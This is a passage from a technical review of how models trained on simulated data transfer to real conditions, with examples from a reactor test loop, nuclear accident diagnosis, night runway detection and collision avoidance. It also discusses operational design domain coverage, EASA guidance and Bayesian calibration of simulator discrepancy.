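For fine-tuning, Almukhametov and colleagues had only 40 measured recordings, each five minutes long. They used 30 for training, nine for validation and one for the final test. To avoid losing what the network had learned from simulation, they gave its parts different learning rates. A learning rate, η, controls how far each update moves a weight:

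new weight = old weight − η × gradient

| Part of the network | Learning rate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Graph layers | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | The pipes and heat exchangers are connected in the same way in the simulator and the real loop |
| Input layers for the controls | 10⁻⁴ | The simulator uses the exact power delivered, while the measured data use the power requested |
| Neural differential equation and output layers | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | Insulation, heat losses and sensor delays differ most between the simulator and the real loop |

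The last part therefore learns ten times as fast as the first. All three rates fall together during training, which keeps their ratios constant.

This is a compromise between freezing layers and retraining everything equally. When the researchers froze the part of the network that encodes the inputs, the network fitted the training data well if it received measured temperatures at each step, but its forecasts became unstable when it used its own predictions instead. Freezing worked better for the Omega fusion shots, perhaps because those networks made a single prediction, so errors could not accumulate from step to step.

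The order of the rates makes sense because each part of this network has a recognisable physical role. In an ordinary network, engineers wouldn't know which layer to adjust for heat loss. However, the researchers don't report a comparison with a uniform rate, so it's unclear how much the layer-wise rates helped.

The paper gives no numerical error on measured data before or after fine-tuning, so it is also unclear how much fine-tuning improved the forecasts. In the one test recording, heater power rose from 0 to 10 kW, fell to 5 kW and then rose to 7 kW. The paper reports that the measured temperatures stayed within the range of 64 forecasts. The researchers produced that range by varying the inputs according to the known uncertainty of the instruments, so it does not include errors in the network itself.

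The only evidence from the real loop for the five hidden volumes is that the forecast temperatures were smooth and physically plausible. This is weak evidence because a battery model with the wrong conductivity also gives smooth, plausible core temperatures. A better check would be to hide one of the 12 working sensors throughout fine-tuning, then compare the forecast with its readings. The researchers plan to study the effect of disabling sensor inputs, although mainly to imitate sensor faults.

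It is also unclear whether the test was extreme. Its highest power was well below the 16 kW limit, and the paper does not give the range of power in the training recordings. The paper reports that SAM differs more and more from the measurements at high power, because it omits three-dimensional mixing and some heat losses that grow with temperature. High power is also where engineers would most want to rely on the simulator.

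### Fifteen per cent outside the training range

In *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters*, Kobayashi, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) tested a model beyond its training range. Their network estimates the pressure and the three components of velocity at 3,977 points inside a heat exchanger. Its inputs are the heat applied to the wall and the temperature and speed of the incoming fluid. They trained it on 1,236 simulations, and its average error was 0.95% on 310 others from the same range.

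They then ran 50 more simulations with all three inputs about 15% outside the training range, half below it and half above. Without further training, the average error rose to 1.75%. It was 2.17% below the range and 1.34% above it, and the largest error in a single case was 3.82%.

The error grew gradually, which is encouraging evidence that the network can extrapolate. But the same simulator produced the training and test data, so the test can't detect errors in the simulator's turbulence equations. Kobayashi and colleagues say the result does not establish that the network will work on experimental data, new geometries or much larger shifts. They call for tests against experiments and other simulators.

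The same type of network was also tested on measured data, but it was trained on measured data too. In one test, it estimated wind speeds high on a mast from sensors at 10, 25 and 50 metres. The error was 4.7% at 80 metres and 14.7% at 100 metres, compared with 28% and 48% for using the 50-metre reading. The training data included measurements from the upper heights, so the test shows that a network can estimate a quantity its input sensors don't record, but it doesn't test transfer from simulation.

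### Accident diagnosis tested on simulators

Models that diagnose accidents in nuclear plants are often trained and tested without measured accident data. In *Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) used a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese pressurised-water reactor, because real fault data are hard to obtain. Their network was 98.8% accurate at distinguishing normal operation from a loss of coolant, a broken steam line and a ruptured steam generator tube.

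That figure means the network usually recognised this simulator's version of accidents. The same simulator produced the training and test data, and every simulated accident began with the plant at full power. The researchers added random noise to imitate real sensors, but this doesn't add physics missing from the simulator. The paper also says in one place that they chose the network's settings by their accuracy on the test data, which would inflate the score.

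Only 6% of the examples represented normal operation, which is also far less than in a working plant. If a monitor made a diagnosis every second and wrongly reported an accident 1% of the time during normal operation, it would give 864 false alarms a day, though its accuracy on this test could still be close to 99%.

Other studies use the same approach. *An open time-series simulated dataset covering various accidents for nuclear power plants* introduced NPPAD, a public dataset generated entirely by the PCTRAN simulator. *Chi-Squared Detection of Physical Accident Signatures in Nuclear Power Plant Data* notes that most earlier studies had used private simulators, so NPPAD at least makes methods easier to compare. *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization* builds even its sensor faults from PCTRAN output, by inserting readings from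 simulated malfunctions into data from simulated normal operation.

*A Sensor Fault-Tolerant Accident Diagnosis System* and *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations* both use a simplified one-dimensional simulator from the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, and both acknowledge that it can't reproduce everything that might happen in a real accident.

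Researchers can make tests harder while still using only simulated data. *Chi-Squared Detection* describes an earlier study that withheld whole families of accidents from the NPPAD training data, then tested whether a detector could recognise them as unfamiliar. The detector scored 0.884 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This test is more informative than one on familiar accidents, but the withheld accidents still follow PCTRAN's equations. According to the same paper, researchers have validated PCTRAN's predictions against the course of the Fukushima Daiichi accident. This validation is some reason to trust the simulator, but it doesn't show that a network trained on simulated data would diagnose a real accident correctly.

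*Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* tested its detector on PCTRAN simulations and on one fault recorded at a real plant, partly because real data can be noisier. The severe accidents in its tests were all simulated. *CTF4Nuclear* (2026) describes data from operating reactors as scarce and proprietary. It proposes a shared set of tests for nuclear models that combines simulations with recordings from two experimental facilities, DYNASTY and TRIGA. Those recordings could show whether a model works on real sensor data, even if they contain no severe accidents.

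## Runway detection at night and evidence of coverage in aviation

Aircraft land at night every day, so researchers can train a runway detector without real night images and then test it on real ones. Nobody can stage a severe reactor accident to test a diagnostic model in the same way.

A runway detector looks for the runway in images from a camera on a landing aircraft and draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around it. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes how a landing system could then find the runway's four corners inside the box and use geometry to calculate the aircraft's position and orientation from them. If the detector misses the runway, these later stages have no input.

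In runway detection, camera images are the measured data and images rendered by a flight simulator are the simulated data. Most papers on the subject call rendered images synthetic.

### Why real images are scarce

Aviation authorities may heavily regulate flights to collect images, and flying outside normal conditions is dangerous. The real images in *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (Chigot, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) came from only 27 airports, all in the United States. Images of the same airport were also very similar because they showed the same runways from nearby points.

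The labels contained errors too. Software calculated each bounding box from the GPS positions of the aircraft and the runway, so a calibration error could put the box in the wrong place. If a cloud hid the runway, the label would still show a box.

A flight simulator avoids these problems. The researchers, most of them at Airbus, used X-Plane 12, which let them choose the aircraft's position, the weather and the time of day. The runway's exact position in the simulator is known, so the labels are accurate. Generative image models can also make artificial images, but they need many real images for training and don't produce labels.

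### Training on simulated nights

Night changes the colours and textures in a picture and leaves the runway's shape the same. Rows of lights mark the runway's outline, and much of the surrounding land is dark. Chigot and colleagues used three groups of images to test whether simulation could prepare a detector for this change:

- 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports, for training;
- 10,000 simulated images from 199 airports, including those 19, also for training;
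- 200 real daytime images and 200 real night images from eight other airports, for testing.

The simulated set had two versions. One had 10,000 daytime images, and the other had 5,000 daytime and 5,000 night images. The training data included no real night images, so this was a withheld-extreme test with night as the extreme.

The detector was Faster R-CNN, a standard network that works in three steps:

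1. A part called the backbone turns the image into a grid of features.
2. Another part proposes regions that might contain an object.
3. The network decides whether each region contains a runway and adjusts the edges of its box.

The network had already learned to detect everyday objects in COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers then trained it to detect runways in five ways: on real images only, on simulated images only, and on both in three arrangements.

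The simplest arrangement drew images at random from the combined set. About one in eleven was real. Another arrangement put equal numbers of real and simulated images in every batch of eight. The last one, CARE, used equal numbers and also aligned the features of real and simulated runways:

loss = detection error + 0.1 × distance between real and simulated runway features

CARE is a form of domain adaptation. Unlike the methods for unlabelled bearing data, it uses labels from both sources, so it can match runways with runways instead of matching whole sets of images. Chigot and colleagues left out the original method's adjustments for differences in object size and frequency because they had only one type of object, with a fairly consistent size and shape.

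All the real training images were taken in daytime, so CARE aligned simulated night runways with real daytime ones. This might teach the network to ignore the difference between day and night, but not how a real night differs from a simulated one, because that requires real night images.

### Results on real night images

The researchers scored each detector by how closely its boxes matched the labels. The match between two boxes is their intersection over union:

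intersection over union = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

If a predicted box has the right size but is a tenth of its width too far left, its intersection over union is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. The final score, average precision, combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of runways that the detector finds. It is averaged over ten thresholds for counting a detection as correct, from an intersection over union of 0.5 up to 0.95. A perfect score is 100.

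| Training images | Day score, simulated images all daytime | Day score, half the simulated images at night | Night score, half the simulated images at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 58.6 | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Simulated only | 59.0 | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, drawn at random | 65.3 | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, in equal numbers | 64.0 | 64.7 | 42.0 |
| Both, in equal numbers, with CARE | 63.7 | 67.5 | 43.8 |

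The detector trained only on real images lost about three quarters of its score at night. In the example picture from Chigot and colleagues, it drew no box, while the other four detectors found the runway. Training on simulated images that included night scenes, without any real runway images, raised the night score by 28 points.

Adding real daytime images to the simulated ones improved detection during the day but barely changed it at night, when the score rose from 43.2 to 43.4. Nearly all the useful information about runways at night therefore seems to have come from the simulator.

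CARE scored highest at night, but only 0.4 points above random mixing. The paper gives one score for each method without a measure of spread, and the test set is small, with 200 images from eight airports. So the experiment doesn't show that alignment helps at night. When all the simulated images showed daytime, CARE did slightly worse than random mixing.

The equal-numbers rule may have limited CARE's performance. With batches of eight and 10,000 updates, training used each real image about 40 times, compared with about seven under random mixing. Since the real images were so repetitive, the extra passes probably added little, and they took the place of more varied simulated images.

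Chigot and colleagues don't report night scores for detectors trained on simulated daytime images alone, so their main result doesn't isolate the effect of the simulated night images. The simulated set also had ten times as many images as the real one, from ten times as many airports, with better labels, and any of these differences could have helped at night. The simulated night images probably account for most of the improvement. A control like the one in the removed-cyclone experiment could have separated their effect from the others.

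It is also unclear how much of the remaining loss at night comes from unrealistic simulation. Night images may be inherently harder, in which case even a detector trained on real night images would score lower at night than by day. The researchers had no such detector for comparison.

A night score of 43 depends on both how many runways the detector found and how accurately it drew the boxes, so it isn't the percentage of runways found. The detector might have found most of them and drawn loose boxes, or missed many and drawn accurate boxes around the others. An aircraft maker would need to know which, because a missed runway and a slightly wide box have different consequences for a landing.

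Night was a convenient condition to test because the researchers already had real night images. They plan to study snow and fog next, which they describe as harder to photograph and to simulate.

### Defining the conditions a detector must handle

A developer who wants approval for a detector must show that the data cover other operating conditions as well as night. The developer first has to write down these conditions as the operational design domain, a term from the car industry that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applies to the AI component of a system. The conditions can include environmental and geographical limits and times of day.

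Cappi and colleagues wrote such a definition for runway detection while building LARD, a public dataset of simulated images and real landing footage. They described the aircraft's position and orientation with six parameters. The table divides each parameter's range into five equal bins.

| Parameter | Range | Width of each bin |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the ground to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (150 m to 5.6 km) | 0.58 nautical miles (1.1 km) |
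| Angle to the left or right of the runway's centreline | −4° to 4° | 1.6° |
| Angle of descent path | −3.8° to −2.2° | 0.32° |
| Yaw (nose left or right) | −10° to 10° | 4° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | 1.6° |
| Roll (one wing lower than the other) | −10° to 10° | 4° |

The detector receives only pixels, so developers also have to work out how these conditions affect the image. Distance and angle determine the size and position of the runway in the image. Weather is harder to translate into image properties, and Cappi and colleagues suggest using ones such as brightness and contrast, with a stated range and distribution for each.

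They also narrowed the domain to make the task manageable. The runway has to be fully visible and have the standard stripes at its start, and the aircraft can be in the landing approach of only one runway. Their image generator, Google Earth Studio, couldn't produce realistic night images or bad weather, so they restricted the domain to clear daylight. This is a reasonable way to handle a gap in coverage, as long as pilots don't use the system outside those limits. A later version of the generator can also use Microsoft Flight Simulator, which removes the need for the restriction.

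### How many combinations to test

Testing each parameter separately would miss problems that depend on combinations, like the pump's warm liquid at low flow. With six parameters in five bins each, the number of combinations is

5⁶ = 15,625

Adding three kinds of light (day, twilight and night) and four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog and snow) raises the number of combinations to 187,500. Even without light and weather, the 1,000 real training images in the runway study could cover at most 6.4% of the combinations.

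A less demanding goal is to cover every pair of values, so that each distance bin appears at least once with each roll bin, each pitch bin with each yaw bin, and so on. Any two parameters have 5 × 5 = 25 combinations, so the developer needs at least 25 cases, and 25 are enough for six parameters with five bins each.

To construct the cases, number the bins of each parameter from 0 to 4. Let *a* be the bin for distance and *b* the bin for the left–right angle, and use all 25 combinations of the two. Set the other four parameters to

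a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

and subtract 5 from any result above 4 until it lies between 0 and 4. Every pair of bins then appears exactly once.

These 25 cases would reveal a detector that always fails at long distance with a steep roll, but they could miss one that fails only when the nose also points left, because they contain only 500 of the 2,500 combinations of three values. Covering pairs is a useful minimum, but much weaker than covering all 15,625 possible cases.

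The distance bins also cover very unequal changes in apparent size. Markings at the aiming point look about eight times as large at the near end of the closest bin as at the far end, but their apparent size changes by only about a quarter across the farthest bin. One image from the closest bin is therefore weak evidence about the rest of that bin. Bins that each cover a doubling of distance would divide the approach more sensibly, and five of them would span almost the same range. Cappi and colleagues found that LARD contained few large bounding boxes, which occur when the aircraft is close, and warned that this could bias training.

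### Removing combinations that don't matter

Developers can reduce the count by leaving out combinations that are impossible or harmless. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose a method for doing this:

1. Combine related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, if this doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety.
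2. Work out which of the remaining parameters depend on each other, and whether the dependence follows from physics or only from patterns in data.
3. Remove combinations that can't occur or aren't critical.
4. Divide the parameters into bins, with narrower bins where small changes matter more.
5. Count how many of the remaining combinations contain at least one tested scenario.
6. Turn the empty combinations into new scenarios, run them, and count again.

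Coverage is the number of filled combinations divided by the number that remain after the third step. The method requires it to reach 100%.

Stefani and colleagues demonstrated the method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Its state consists of the height difference between the aircraft, their two vertical speeds, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. With the researchers' bins, there are

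100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000

combinations. They used a single bin for the previous advice because it doesn't describe the positions or movements of the aircraft. They also used one for the other aircraft's vertical speed, because it flew level in all their scenarios. This left 192,000 combinations.

They then used physics to remove encounters that couldn't become dangerous in time. An aircraft that climbs or descends at up to 3,200 feet a minute covers at most 53 feet a second. If a near collision means passing within 100 feet vertically, the largest relevant height difference is

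100 + 53 × seconds remaining

up to the system's limit of 1,500 feet. With ten seconds left, an aircraft 1,000 feet above can't come close enough, so those combinations need no tests. After about 26 seconds, the full range of heights is relevant.

The researchers also removed every encounter in which the aircraft were moving apart vertically. Together, the two rules cut the number of combinations by 60%, to 76,416. Nearly two million recorded states from earlier work filled only 2,001 of these, or 2.6%. The low figure is unsurprising because the earlier scenarios weren't meant to cover the whole domain, but it shows that even a large dataset can leave most of a domain uncovered.

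The rule about aircraft moving apart is too broad and removes some safety-relevant combinations, although Stefani and colleagues say that the reduction keeps them all. Suppose the other aircraft is 50 feet above, the closest approach is two seconds away, and the pilot's own aircraft is descending at 500 feet a minute. The gap grows by only about 17 feet, to 67 feet. This is a near collision by the paper's threshold, yet the rule removes it. Calculating the height difference at the closest approach would easily correct the rule, but the example shows that a mistake in the third step can create a coverage hole that the final percentage doesn't reflect.

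The reduction from 55 million combinations also depends on the other aircraft flying level. If that aircraft can climb or descend, developers have to restore its 32 speed bins, and the gap between the two aircraft can close twice as fast. A 100% score for the smaller set would provide no evidence about those encounters.

### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts can often state the range of each parameter but find it hard to say which combinations occur. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the usual order and derive the operational design domain from recorded conditions. Each recorded condition supports the conditions near it, and the support fades with distance:

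support from point i = exp(−½ × (distance from point i / width)²)

The formula is for one parameter; with several, each has its own width. The method combines the support from all the points:

total support = 1 − (1 − support from point 1) × (1 − support from point 2) × …

If two points each give a condition a support of 0.6, its total support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. A condition belongs to the domain if its total support reaches a threshold. Points in densely recorded regions have larger widths, so the domain fills the small gaps between them, while an isolated point has little influence.

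Developers can also supply conditions they know are outside the domain. The method then shrinks the widths of the most influential nearby points until the support at each of these conditions is low enough.

The new method works better than drawing a convex boundary around all the data, which would include any hole in the middle. When the researchers removed a region of VerticalCAS conditions from the data, the convex boundary still included 55% of the test points from that region. The new method included 4%, and 0.55% after the researchers marked the region's recorded points as outside the domain.

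The method was less successful at recovering valid conditions that nobody had recorded. The researchers applied it to 622,110 recorded states of the vertical collision-avoidance system and 385,925 of a horizontal one, and compared the results with the known domains. More than 99% of the test conditions it accepted were valid. But at the threshold the researchers calibrated, it recognised only 59% of valid test conditions for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one.

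They had set that threshold to exclude no more than about 10% of valid conditions. That limit applies only to future conditions that resemble the recorded ones, so it didn't cover the many test conditions from parts of the domain with no recordings.

Christensen and colleagues state that their method leaves out valid conditions missing from the data and keeps unsafe conditions that the data contain. They intend it to support expert judgement, not replace it. This matters for rare conditions because the method, applied to the pump's log, would set the domain at roughly 20 to 60 °C. The documentation would then show no gap in coverage, but the liquid could still reach 120 °C when the cooling failed. The derived domain is more useful as a description of the conditions the data cover, which a runtime monitor can use to warn that a system has left them.

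### Filled bins and realistic images

A simulator can produce an image for each of the 15,625 bins within hours, for night as well as day. Coverage would then be 100%, even if every simulated runway light looked wrong.

Stefani and colleagues stress that a filled bin shows only that someone tested the region, not that the model behaves correctly there. They draw a comparison with computer scientist Jeffrey Voas's model of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if the program runs the faulty code, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Filling a bin meets only the first condition.

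Simulated images may also be inaccurate. Suppose real runway lights glare in a wet camera lens, but the simulator draws them as neat points. The simulator would then omit a real effect, as the pump simulator omitted boiling, and a detector could pass the simulated test in every night bin but fail in the same bins on a real approach.

Cappi and colleagues apply four data requirements from ED-324/ARP6983, a certification standard that a joint EUROCAE and SAE working group was then preparing.

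| Requirement | Meaning | What it asks of simulated runway images |
|---|---|---|
| Source suitability | The source is appropriate for the purpose | Developers should compare the images with camera images taken in real conditions |
| Completeness | The dataset covers the operational design domain, by stated criteria | The images should cover the operating conditions and typical landing scenarios |
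| Representativeness | The data cover the full range of each parameter and follow the specified distribution | Developers should check the distribution of each image property, such as the runway's position |
| Accuracy | The data and labels are faithful to the real values | Each label should mark the runway precisely and without ambiguity |

Simulation makes three of these much easier to meet. The generator can place the aircraft anywhere in the approach, sample positions from a chosen distribution, and calculate the runway's corners exactly. Source suitability remains difficult. Cappi and colleagues say that accepting simulated images requires a rationale and some form of verification, which they leave to future work. They chose Google Earth Studio because its images looked relatively realistic, but a network may respond differently to simulated and real images even when the simulated ones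 look realistic to a person.

Comparing the properties of simulated and real images can reveal some differences. In LARD, runways in the real test images tended to lie further towards the bottom right than in the simulated ones, probably because of the cameras' positions in the cockpit. This comparison requires real images, so it can't be made for a condition that nobody has photographed. Simulated and real images can also match in brightness and runway position but differ in ways that nobody measured.

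Developers can also check what the detector relies on. Cappi and colleagues divide the contents of an image by how much they should matter to the detector. The runway's shape and main markings are essential. A control tower or tyre marks may help, but the detector should still work without them. The colour of nearby vegetation should have no effect, and cars or a central divider suggest that the "runway" is a motorway. If an analysis shows that the detector depends on vegetation, developers need to change the training data or retrain the detector. The same analysis might reveal that the detector relies on a quirk of the simulator.

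The runway study shows that detectors can perform worse in a condition even when their training data cover it well. Half the simulated training images showed night scenes, from 199 airports, but the four detectors trained on this dataset scored 14 to 24 points lower on real night images than on real daytime ones.

Developers could show the difference by reporting coverage separately for real and simulated images. They could also use the 25 cases that cover every pair as a plan for collecting real night images, leaving out any that would be unsafe to fly. If real and simulated results agreed in those cases, that would be some evidence that the simulator is realistic elsewhere in the domain, but much weaker evidence that it is realistic in fog.

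### What the European regulator asks for

EASA's main guidance on data is its concept paper for machine-learning applications, updated as Issue 02 in 2024. In a passage quoted by Stefani and colleagues, EASA expects "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", with the necessary completeness and representativeness. They also report that EASA suggests dividing the parameter space into small boxes to check how densely the data fill it. The guidance does not specify how complete the coverage must be, and Stefani and colleagues aim to fill that gap with their method.

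An earlier report by EASA and Collins Aerospace proposed checking that each part of the domain contains enough examples. According to Stefani and colleagues, the report didn't specify how small the parts should be, and its case study used visual inspection of a plot to assess the result.

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose one landing in a thousand is in fog. A representative set of 10,000 images would contain about ten with fog, far too few to cover 15,625 combinations of position and orientation. A set with equal numbers of foggy and clear images would cover fog much better but would no longer match real traffic. Developers may therefore need to report results for each condition separately.

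The sentence on test coverage doesn't specify how much of the test set can be simulated. This matters because a developer could rarely cover every combination with real images. The developer would have to justify each simulator as a source of test data under the draft industry standard's source-suitability requirement. A simulator good enough for clear daylight might be inadequate for night or snow.

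EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers data-driven systems that assist people or work in a team with them. These could include a runway detector that helps a pilot.

The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk systems. The Act's duties for AI safety components in products will apply from 2 August 2028, after a delay agreed this year. But Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that the Act applies to civil aviation only to a limited extent and relies on aviation law to add the AI requirements. The detailed requirements for a runway detector will therefore depend mainly on EASA's rules.

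Those rules are unfinished. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the public comment period on the proposal had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general requirements to individual areas of aviation.

The guidance is also still changing. EASA (2026) opened a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, including operations in which the human user may be remote or absent. If no pilot is watching the runway, nobody on board can correct a detector that fails in a condition for which its developers had only simulated data.

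## Estimating and limiting error where nothing has been measured

An aircraft maker with only simulated images of fog and a plant with only simulated readings from a pump at 110 °C have the same problem. Both need to know how wrong a model could be in conditions where they have nothing to compare it with. The residual risk follows from a short argument:

1. Engineers learn the discrepancy (measured value minus simulated value) from conditions they have measured.
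2. They then rely on the model in conditions they have not measured.
3. Its accuracy in those conditions therefore depends on an assumption about how the discrepancy continues.

Transfer learning involves such an assumption even if nobody writes it down. In the two-weight model of the pump's vibration, fine-tuning extended the discrepancy in a straight line from 0.2 mm/s at 60 °C to 0.7 mm/s at 110 °C. Domain adaptation relies on λ, the unknown term in the error bound, being small.

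### Simulator, discrepancy and noise

Statisticians usually write the problem in the form that Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001) introduced in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*:

measurement at x = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here η(x, θ) is the simulator's output under condition x with parameters θ, δ(x) is the discrepancy and ε is random sensor noise. Engineers had typically calibrated θ alone. Kennedy and O'Hagan's method estimates θ and δ together, so the parameters don't have to absorb all the simulator's errors. One of their test cases was a release of radiation at Tomsk in Russia.

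They describe the discrepancy δ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. The simplest form starts by assuming that the discrepancy averages zero and that similar conditions have similar discrepancies. Measurements then shift the estimate towards the observed differences, but their effect fades with distance. Far from the data, the estimated discrepancy returns to zero and the prediction is the simulator's output.

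Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied how well this works on a very simple machine that turns effort x into work. O'Hagan (2015) gives the details in a talk, *Inverting an Imperfect Model*. In the simulator, work is proportional to effort:

simulated work = βx

In the real machine, friction and other losses take a growing share:

real work = 0.65x / (1 + x/20)

The parameter β is the machine's efficiency at very low effort, where losses hardly matter, and its true value is 0.65. The table shows the results when engineers ignore the discrepancy and choose the β that best fits noisy readings.

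| Number of readings | β from efforts of 0.1 to 4 | β from efforts of 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.533 ± 0.023 |
| 31 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.529 ± 0.011 |
| 91 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.528 ± 0.007 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0.529 |

More readings make the estimate of β more certain but no closer to the true value of 0.65. The best-fitting value also depends on the range of efforts, so a simulator tuned in one range is wrong in another. At an effort of 20, the simulator with β = 0.565 predicts 11.3 units of work, while the real machine produces 6.5. The true β gives a worse prediction of 13 units, because the tuned value partly compensated for losses that the simulator omits. Even with the right parameter, engineers would need to know the discrepancy between simulator and machine at an effort of 20.

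Adding a Gaussian process for the discrepancy solves the problem inside the measured range. With readings at efforts up to 4, predictions at 1.5 are accurate and improve with more data. At an effort of 6, more readings from below 4 don't improve the prediction. O'Hagan describes the prediction there as acceptable but says predictions get worse further out. The method gives a wide range of uncertainty, but he warns that even this may be too narrow.

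The data can't settle the matter because for any β there is a discrepancy that makes the total match reality exactly:

δ(x) = real work − βx

Perfect readings at every effort up to 4 would determine the sum of the simulator output and the discrepancy in that range, but not how much each contributes or how the discrepancy continues above 4.

Engineers can use what they know about friction to narrow the possibilities. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan specified that the discrepancy and its slope are zero at zero effort, and that the discrepancy then becomes increasingly negative. They recovered the true β only with realistic assumptions of this kind. To extrapolate, engineers also have to know how the losses behave at efforts they have never measured.

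O'Hagan's other example is an object in a hot medium, which warms up and then cools as the medium cools. When he fitted a simplified simulator to 91 readings from early in the warming, it predicted a peak temperature of 19.4 with an uncertainty of about 1.6. The real peak was 12.2. Readings that continued past the peak brought the prediction to 11.9, but the error was still about four times the stated uncertainty.

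Newer methods still require assumptions about the discrepancy. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (Woody, Ghaffari and Hund, 2019) makes this point about calibration methods in general. *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Li and Xiong, 2026) separates the error that remains with the true parameters from the error caused by wrong ones. It does this by fixing the average of the remaining error over chosen regions, at zero if engineers have no better information. The paper reports accurate predictions of how mirrors used in chip-making respond to temperatures far above those in the training data.

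That result is encouraging, but the method depends on choosing suitable regions. In the friction example, the simulator with the true β always predicts too much work, so its average error is never zero. The error is close to zero at very low effort, so an engineer who chose that region would get nearly the right β. Choosing a high-effort region would bring back the original bias.

### Three continuations of the same measurements

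Conclusions can depend heavily on the assumed continuation. For example, suppose the discrepancy for another of the pump's readings is 1, 2 and 3 units at 20, 40 and 60 °C, with each value accurate to within 1 unit. The pump is safe at 120 °C if the discrepancy there is no more than 10 units.

| Assumed discrepancy | 20 °C | 40 °C | 60 °C | 80 °C | 100 °C | 120 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
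| Line: 0.05x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Curve: 1 + (x − 20)²/800 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 5.5 | 9 | 13.5 |

The constant, the line and the curve all fit the measurements. The safety margin of 10 is large enough under the constant and the line, but too small under the curve. Averaging the three predictions gives about 7, which looks safe, but the measurements don't justify weighting them equally.

More accurate sensors might rule out these particular formulas, but others would remain. For example, this curve passes exactly through 1, 2 and 3:

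0.05x + (x − 20)(x − 40)(x − 60)/64,000

Between 20 and 60 °C it stays within 0.05 units of the straight line, yet it also reaches 13.5 at 120 °C.

Physical knowledge can do what the measurements can't. Suppose engineers can show that the discrepancy never grows faster at high temperatures than at low ones. The steepest growth consistent with the measurements is then from 0 at 20 °C to 4 at 60 °C, or 0.1 units per degree. Continuing at that rate gives

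4 + 0.1 × 60 = 10

at 120 °C, so the margin just holds.

Now suppose that the simulator omits a process, such as boiling, that begins at 100 °C and adds 0.5 units to the discrepancy for every degree above that. At 120 °C it adds 10 units, so the total discrepancy is 12 even if the rest stays at 2. The process doesn't affect the measurements at 20, 40 and 60 °C, so no method of fitting them can reveal it. The assumption about growth also fails, even if the engineers justified it correctly for all the physics they had considered.

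A simulator's accuracy under ordinary conditions is limited evidence of its accuracy under extreme ones. *Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) cautions that what researchers learn about the discrepancy between simulation and measurement in one set of conditions may not apply in another.

### Varying the simulator's parameters

Engineers often train a model on many versions of the simulator as a precaution. In parameter randomisation, also called domain randomisation, they draw values such as mass or friction at random for each simulated run, hoping that a model that works across the whole range will also work on the real system.

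*How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compares this with measuring the parameters. Rizvi and Tomar trained controllers for a pendulum, using a second simulator with a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden length of 1.5 in place of the real pendulum. Before any measurements, they assumed that both values were 1.0.

Varying these assumed values by up to 50% gave masses between 0.5 and 1.5, so training never included the true mass. Controllers trained with this variation scored −764 on the hidden pendulum, practically the same as the −771 scored by those trained without it. Scores closer to zero are better.

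A wider range, from 0.3 to 3.0 for both parameters, did include the true values but raised the score only to −749. Rizvi and Tomar suggest that a controller trained to handle every plausible pendulum is mediocre on any particular one. They acknowledge that the widest ranges may also have needed longer training.

Measurement helped much more. Controllers trained with parameters estimated from ten recordings of the hidden pendulum scored −344. Varying those estimates by up to 50% made the results worse. Randomisation without measurements did help in one test, where the true values were even further from the assumed ones.

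The comparison favours measurement because both pendulums obey the same equations, so the right parameter values make the simulator exact. Rizvi and Tomar say randomisation may be more valuable when the simulator's equations are wrong. Even then, randomisation has to produce effects similar to the missing one. For example, varying the simulated vibration directly might make a pump monitor less sensitive to the error from leaving out boiling.

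Engineers can sometimes detect that their range was too narrow. Lakshminarayanan, Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a Simulation-Driven Estimator*, use a network to estimate a system's parameters from a recording, then check the estimate as follows:

1. Run the simulator many times with the estimated parameters and different random noise.
2. Summarise each simulated recording, and the original recording, as a few features.
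3. Measure how far each recording's features are from the simulated average, allowing for their normal spread.
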